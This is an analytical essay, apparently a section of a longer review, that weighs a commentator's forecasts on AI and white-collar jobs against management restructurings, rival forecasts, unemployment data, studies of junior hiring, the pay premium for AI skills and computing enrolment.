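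Klarna, which Jones cites against AI-only customer service, is a more useful warning. Zepeda (2026), in *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say*, writes that Klarna cut 700 customer service roles, watched quality decline and started hiring again. But the 700 figure is Klarna's 2024 estimate of how many full-time agents' work its AI assistant was doing, not a count of dismissals. In 2025 the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant for routine inquiries and did not go back to its old staffing.

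### The three jobs inside management

In his 2025 guide to technology jobs, Jones gave senior managers and directors the worst outlook because much of their work is filtering information as it moves up and down a company. By April 2026 he was warning companies against removing managers carelessly. In an executive briefing, he cites the consulting firm Korn Ferry's finding that 44% of American workers had seen their company remove at least one level of managers within a year. He argues that these companies removed three jobs at once, and that AI was ready to do only one of them.

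That one is routing, which means moving information between people and teams, such as collecting status updates or passing on a policy change. Managers also do what Jones calls sensemaking, or working out what the information means for a decision. If a team keeps missing deadlines, somebody has to find out whether the cause is a technical problem, a bad plan or a manager who reports only good news. The remaining job is accountability with feedback, which involves answering for the team's results, telling people whether they are on track and helping them improve.

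This is clearer than the 2025 verdict, because filtering mixes routing with sensemaking, but it may not be much more reassuring for directors. Jones estimates that sensemaking will be automated in 18 to 36 months, between late 2027 and spring 2029, and says accountability "may never be fully automatable". He sounds more cautious in the accompanying video. According to *Unbundling Management*, a machine-written summary, he expects people to keep a part in sensemaking even if AI becomes ten times better. A director who mostly interprets other people's reports would be wise to plan for late 2027.

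Jones also describes what goes wrong when a company removes all three jobs. Without sensemaking, six people read the same strategy memo and propose six incompatible responses, and nobody has the authority to choose. Executives mistake this for poor communication and add meetings, which only adds routing. Without feedback, good employees who could work elsewhere start interviewing. He says Valve, Zappos, Medium and GitHub all had these problems, and he expects today's companies to restore management layers within two years if they misread the problem.

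### Kimi, Block and Meta

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, went furthest. *I Watched 3 Companies Lay Off Their Managers* (2026), another machine-written summary of the video, describes a firm of 300 people with no titles, hierarchy or formal targets. AI agents do the routing, and a product manager can start three agents in the morning and have code shipping by midday. Five co-founders each do the sensemaking for about 50 people, and employees are supposed to judge their own performance. Jones reports extraordinary speed, but also burnout, crying in meetings and senior staff leaving. One former employee described arriving at work and not knowing what to do.

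Accounts from people who left can't show how common these problems are, but the size of the teams makes the lack of feedback believable. A co-founder who gave each of 50 people half an hour a week would spend 25 hours on it.

Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, plans to replace each management function separately. An AI "world model" of the company handles routing. For 90 days, a directly responsible individual has full authority to solve a problem that crosses teams. Player-coaches do their own work while developing other people. According to the recruitment podcast Chad and Cheese, Block's reasoning is that remote work leaves records that a machine can read, so AI can manage the context that middle managers used to carry.

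Jones considers this the most inventive of the three designs but says that Block has not fully tried it. Block therefore can't yet have hit the "same wall" that the video's title attributes to all three companies. The summary puts Block's cut at half its workforce, but Wellable, which sells workplace wellness programmes, puts the planned cut at roughly 40% of more than 10,000 employees. Wellable also notes that this returned Block to about its size in late 2020. Much of the cut may therefore have reversed pandemic hiring, regardless of what AI could do.

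Meta kept its hierarchy but gave fewer managers larger teams, used AI to help with routing and cut the lowest-rated 5% of staff. Jones credits this approach with faster product releases and a strong share price, but also cites internal reports of unsustainable pressure. However, Gergely was reporting on Meta's removal of management layers in February 2023, long before AI agents could do much of a manager's routing. Meta's results are weak evidence about replacing managers with AI, and its share price depends on more than its management structure.

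### His advice to executives and managers

Jones tells executives to replace routing, protect feedback and concentrate sensemaking, in that order. A company would first automate its status reports and policy updates, then make sure every employee still has someone to coach them, and only then give the hard judgments to a few named people with real authority, as Block plans to do. The order is sensible because automating routing frees time for coaching, whereas a company that dismisses its managers first has nobody left to coach. Jones advises managers to show that they can interpret ambiguous information, to coach, and to do some of the team's work themselves.

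He also offers managers a one-week audit of their calendar, but only subscribers to his executive tier can see the steps. A manager could do a simple version by marking each hour as routing, sensemaking or feedback. Suppose a manager of eight people finds 20 hours of routing, 12 of sensemaking and 8 of feedback. By Jones's reasoning, half of this job is at risk and the other half is fairly safe. But if AI does the routing, the manager has time to do the sensemaking and feedback for a second team of eight. The company then needs half as many managers, even though AI does none of the work Jones considers human.

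Jassy would probably welcome that result. He argues that extra layers of management weaken ownership among the people doing the work, who should make easily reversed decisions themselves. Jones agrees that flattening is the right direction but objects to how companies do it. Turner (2026), in *The middle manager cuts saving you millions today will cost you everything*, goes further, arguing that companies are destroying the place where future leaders learn, much as Jones argues about juniors. In one example, a technology company saved $3.2 million by cutting 70% of its engineering managers, left one vice president with 47 direct reports and lost its best senior engineer. Turner doesn't name the company and runs a talent consultancy, so the story illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

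Zepeda, himself a workplace consultant, describes broader evidence from a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at billion-dollar companies already using AI agents or other automation. Eighty percent had cut staff, some by as much as 20%. The companies that cut most had nearly the same financial returns as those that cut least, and in several cases those that cut less did better. Some companies soon had to rehire people they had let go.

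This supports Jones's view that layoffs are a poor way to profit from AI. It doesn't show that keeping staff is more profitable, because companies that cut heavily may have been in worse shape to begin with, and new projects can take years to earn money. It also doesn't show that cutting staff hurts companies. If returns are about the same either way, an executive under pressure to free up money this year still has a reason to choose layoffs.

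## How his forecast compares with other forecasts and the employment data

Jones expects AI to disrupt every office job by mid-2028 without causing mass unemployment. This puts him between forecasters who expect office work to collapse and those who see little sign of it. Layoffs at a few companies can't show whether he is right about the whole economy, but the unemployment figures so far support his forecast. Studies of young workers support his view that junior workers are the worst affected, but they are also evidence against his explanation for it.

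### Rival forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known warning in May 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

Unemployment would reach 20% only if a great many experienced people lost their jobs in addition to those entry-level losses. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an economic model from September 2026, puts knowledge workers at about 62% of American workers. If a sixth of them held entry-level jobs, a share invented for this example, halving those jobs would put about 5% of all workers out of work. That would raise unemployment from roughly 4% to 9%, even if none of the people who lost those jobs found other work.

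Amodei has shifted his emphasis since then. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he sounded much more like Jones, arguing that when AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% grows to fill the worker's time and each person produces about ten times as much. In June he again raised the possibility of "significant enduring job loss" in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (quoted in Business Today, 2026), and he urged everyone involved to minimise or prevent it. Most recently, he said that risks to jobs may limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposes a pause by the American industry alone (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, 7 December 2026). That brief report includes no new figure from him, so the May 2025 forecast, which runs until May 2030, remains the one to test.

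Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, made a much milder forecast in a July 2026 essay, writing that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". His reason, Lichtenberg reports, is that AI is "stubbornly jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at closely related ones. McCrory found no occupation in which people use Anthropic's model, Claude, for every task listed in the US Labor Department's catalogue. He also found that people with more expertise in their field succeed with Claude more often and recover better when it makes a mistake.

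The finding about expertise is good independent evidence for Jones's belief that the gains will go to people who can direct and check AI. The finding about tasks is less reassuring than it sounds, because a firm can cut three of its ten customer service staff without fully automating anyone's job.

McCrory's forecast covers only one year. He and his co-authors also modelled three scenarios for the period to 2030, without giving odds for any of them. Jones's forecast is closest to the middle one, which Anthropic calls "substantial". In this scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies still do most of it without AI. Unemployment rises only to 4.6%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). About 2.5% of all workers have to leave knowledge work, and most of them find jobs in other occupations by 2030.

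This scenario has no mass unemployment, but it would still disappoint many of Jones's readers. Average pay in knowledge work stays flat, while pay rises in the occupations that AI affects least, such as nursing and electrical work. Workers receive about 56 cents of each dollar the economy produces, down from about 60, and the owners of capital receive the rest. Jones could be right about who does well within an office, because the model doesn't follow individual workers. Average pay could stay flat even if people who manage AI well got large raises and their colleagues took pay cuts.

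In the extreme scenario, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks, can do nearly all of those on its own, and creates essentially no new ones for people. Axios reports that AI does nearly a third of all the work in the economy in this scenario. Employment in knowledge work falls by more than 20% and overall unemployment reaches almost 12%. The worst case that Amodei's economists modelled therefore only just reaches the range he gave in 2025. Some economists who reviewed the model thought this case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

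That disagreement was central to a debate in November 2026 between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They discussed whether AI could improve itself through better software alone, without more computing power, and make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after.

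Erdil is often the sceptic in such debates, but his forecast is hardly comforting for a young worker. Someone aged 25 in 2026 will be 39 in 2040, with more than half a career to go. Jones's forecast covers only the next two or three years, so even if it is completely correct, it might not help that person decide what to do at 35.

### The forecasts Jones borrowed

Jones bases his hopes for new jobs partly on figures from the World Economic Forum, which surveys employers about their plans. The 97 million new roles "by 2025" in his guide appear to come from the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2020*. *How AI Is Changing the Job Market* (2026), an anonymous blog post, repeats the Forum's full projection of 85 million jobs lost and 97 million created, which gives Jones's net gain of 12 million. The Forum made this projection two years before ChatGPT's release. Jones used it in August 2025, when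 he could have asked whether the jobs had appeared.

In the same guide, he cites 92 million jobs displaced by 2030. That figure comes from the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which also projects 170 million new jobs, according to eWeek's *170 Million New Jobs, 92 Million Lost*. Jones therefore took the job losses from the newer report and the job gains from the older one. The newer report's figures give a net gain of 78 million jobs, more than six times the figure he used. The mistake looks careless rather than slanted, since it weakened his own case.

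Neither pair of figures is much use to a technology worker. The 2025 projection covers the whole world and many causes of change, including ageing populations and the move to clean energy. The Forum attributes only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones to AI and information processing. It expects farm work to add the most jobs of any occupation, and that growth is not evidence that companies will hire people to manage fleets of AI agents.

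*AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, is easier to compare with Jones's forecast because it covers one country and one cause. Forrester expects AI and automation to eliminate 10.4 million American jobs by 2030, more than the 8.7 million lost in the Great Recession. But the recession's losses came within about two years, and people have more time to find other work when losses are spread over a longer period. Jones could therefore accept Forrester's figure and still expect no mass unemployment.

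| Forecaster | Size | Timing | Mechanism | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Disruption in every office job, no mass unemployment | By mid-2027 to mid-2028 | AI makes tasks cheaper and creates new problems for people to solve | Workers learn to direct and check AI |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs, 10–20% unemployment | Between 2026 and 2030 | AI may substitute for human labour in general | Tax AI companies, pay a basic income, reward firms for keeping staff |
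| McCrory | No noticeable rise in unemployment from AI | To mid-2027 | AI is uneven and works best with skilled people | Plan for several scenarios |
| World Economic Forum | 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created worldwide | By 2030 | Technology, ageing, clean energy and other trends | Retrain workers |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | AI keeps improving, probably without a sudden software-driven leap | Too early to pause AI |

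These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, since Jones and McCrory could be right about 2027, Amodei about 2030 and Erdil about 2040. They differ more over who should act. Jones tells workers to learn new skills, while Amodei wants governments to fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, either by taxing AI companies or by raising capital gains tax (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026). *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from Amodei's company Anthropic, also sets out policies for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. Jones's advice suits the lowest of these levels, at which most people who lose a job can find another, but it would help much less at the highest.

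### Unemployment so far

The employment data support Jones's claim that AI has not caused mass unemployment well. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, there was roughly one job opening for each unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. Low overall unemployment could hide trouble in particular jobs, so McCrory also compared workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate with workers whose tasks they don't. Unemployment had not risen any faster in the first group.

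*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) ranks occupations by what AI can do and by how much people actually use it for that work. Massenkoff and McCrory looked for a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations would double from 3% to 6%. Fortune (2026) reports that their method would clearly detect such a rise and that, as of March, no such rise had happened.

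The method is much worse at detecting harm to graduates. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so people who have never had a job have no occupation in the data. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead counts as employed. Junior hiring could therefore fall a long way without raising unemployment among programmers.

Low unemployment in 2026 also doesn't show whether Jones's or Amodei's forecast is right, because neither required unemployment to have risen by then. But it does make the early end of Amodei's range look wrong.

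### Young workers and junior hiring

The evidence for a split between junior and senior workers is stronger, and most of it comes from two studies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), by three Stanford economists, uses monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compares occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. The economists allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, so shrinking companies alone don't explain the result.

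In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) of Harvard University compared firms instead of occupations. They used résumés and job postings covering 62 million workers at about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters had fallen by nearly 8% relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline in junior employment came mostly from reduced hiring, not dismissals.

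Jones is therefore right that juniors are doing worse than seniors, but the pattern doesn't fit his explanation very well. He blames AI-polished résumés, which leave employers unable to tell who is worth hiring. If that were the main cause, juniors should struggle about equally at firms that adopt AI and firms that don't, because both receive the same résumés, but the Harvard study found a gap between the two groups of firms. The Stanford result is easier to reconcile with his explanation, since polished résumés may be most common in the same office jobs that AI can do. Even so, both studies better fit the simpler explanation that AI is doing some of the work employers used to give juniors.

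AI is probably not the only cause. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to over 5% by mid-2023, just as ChatGPT was spreading. Higher rates are especially bad for junior hiring because a firm pays for training now and benefits later. If a junior will be worth $300,000 to a firm in five years, that is worth about $285,000 today at 1% interest, but only about $235,000 at 5%. Many technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic, and from 2022 an American tax rule made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years.

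These other causes should be taken seriously because the gap between firms in the Harvard study opened in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have handed much junior work to AI. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also be those that hired most heavily in 2021. But interest rates don't explain everything either. The Stanford economists found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, and higher rates should also have hurt young workers in jobs that AI can't do.

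The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) concludes that AI may be part of the reason young white-collar workers are struggling. It puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. Human resources executives say they see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and in decisions not to hire. McCrory also accepts that hiring of young people has slowed in the jobs most exposed to AI. It won't be possible to establish the cause quickly from official statistics. The Argument, an online magazine, points out that the technology sector lost 57,000 jobs in a year, but that this figure doesn't show how many were lost to AI coding agents.

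### Rising postings, fewer juniors

Jones's K-shaped market can be consistent with these studies. Demand for AI skills, as measured by job postings, can grow rapidly while young people lose ground in employment, because the number of jobs employers advertise and the number of people at work can easily move in opposite directions.

Suppose a firm has 100 juniors, and each year 30 of them leave or are promoted. Last year it advertised 30 junior posts and 20 senior ones, and filled them all. This year it advertises 15 junior posts and 45 senior ones. Its postings have risen 20%, from 50 to 60, but once it fills them it will have only 85 juniors. It hasn't dismissed anyone, so layoff counts wouldn't show the drop either.

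KPMG's figures fit this pattern, with AI-related postings growing overall while the entry-level ones among them declined. Postings can also rise when employers take longer to fill them, since a job that stays open for three months appears in three monthly counts. Payroll records are much better evidence of whether young people are getting work.

### The pay premium for AI skills

Jones guessed in 2025 that the pay premium for AI skills, which he put at 28% or 21%, would be higher a year later. The 28% matches a 2025 figure from Lightcast, a company that analyses job postings. Lightcast found that postings listing at least one AI skill offered about $18,000 a year more than those listing none. The accounting firm PwC, whose *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer* is on Jones's reading list, reported a premium of 56%.

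The two companies measured the premium differently, so their figures don't establish that it doubled. PwC compared jobs within the same occupation, which should make the gap smaller because it removes the effect of AI skills being common in well-paid occupations. PwC's gap is still twice as large, so the measurements must differ in other ways too, such as which skills they count and which countries they cover.

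PwC's own figure rose from 25% in its 2024 edition. This is better evidence of growth than a comparison with Lightcast, but it covers the year before Jones made his guess. Testing the guess would require Lightcast's figure for 2026, calculated in the same way. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because nearly three-quarters of technology postings mentioned an AI skill in Dice's data for May 2026, so a mention no longer identifies a small group of specialists.

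None of these figures measures how much a particular worker would gain by learning AI. Employers that ask for AI skills may be richer, based in expensive cities or looking for more experienced people, so they might have paid more anyway. An accountant earning $70,000 shouldn't expect a 28% raise, or nearly $20,000, from taking a course in AI. A study that followed the same people before and after they learned the skills would give a much better estimate of the gain than any count of job advertisements.

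### Software engineering and falling enrolment

In August 2025 Jones told young people not to run from software engineering, but many have. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%.

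The decline shows that students did not take advice like his, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad. Enrolment reflects the expectations of students and their parents, who read the same headlines as everyone else. Someone who started a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, in a job market no one can observe yet. Enrolment also depends on other things, such as visa rules. These could account for part of the larger fall in graduate computing programmes in the United States, which depend heavily on foreign students.

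Falling enrolment could help the students who stay if the number of jobs falls more slowly than the number of graduates, because fewer graduates would then compete for each job. American computing enrolment also dropped for several years after the dot-com crash, and employers later complained that they couldn't find enough programmers. But if graduates fall by 18% and junior openings fall by 40%, each graduate's chances are more than a quarter worse.

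The progress of AI is a better reason to doubt Jones's advice than the enrolment figures are. He expected engineers to find plenty of work repairing careless AI-written code. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models did most of the programming at the biggest AI companies, though four years earlier they had struggled to produce one sensible line of code. Models that good can also do much of the repair. Jones's advice to learn how large systems fit together may still be sound, but a student who follows it may not find a junior job in which to use it. A fair test would compare the jobs and pay of computing graduates in 2030 with those of similar students who chose another subject.
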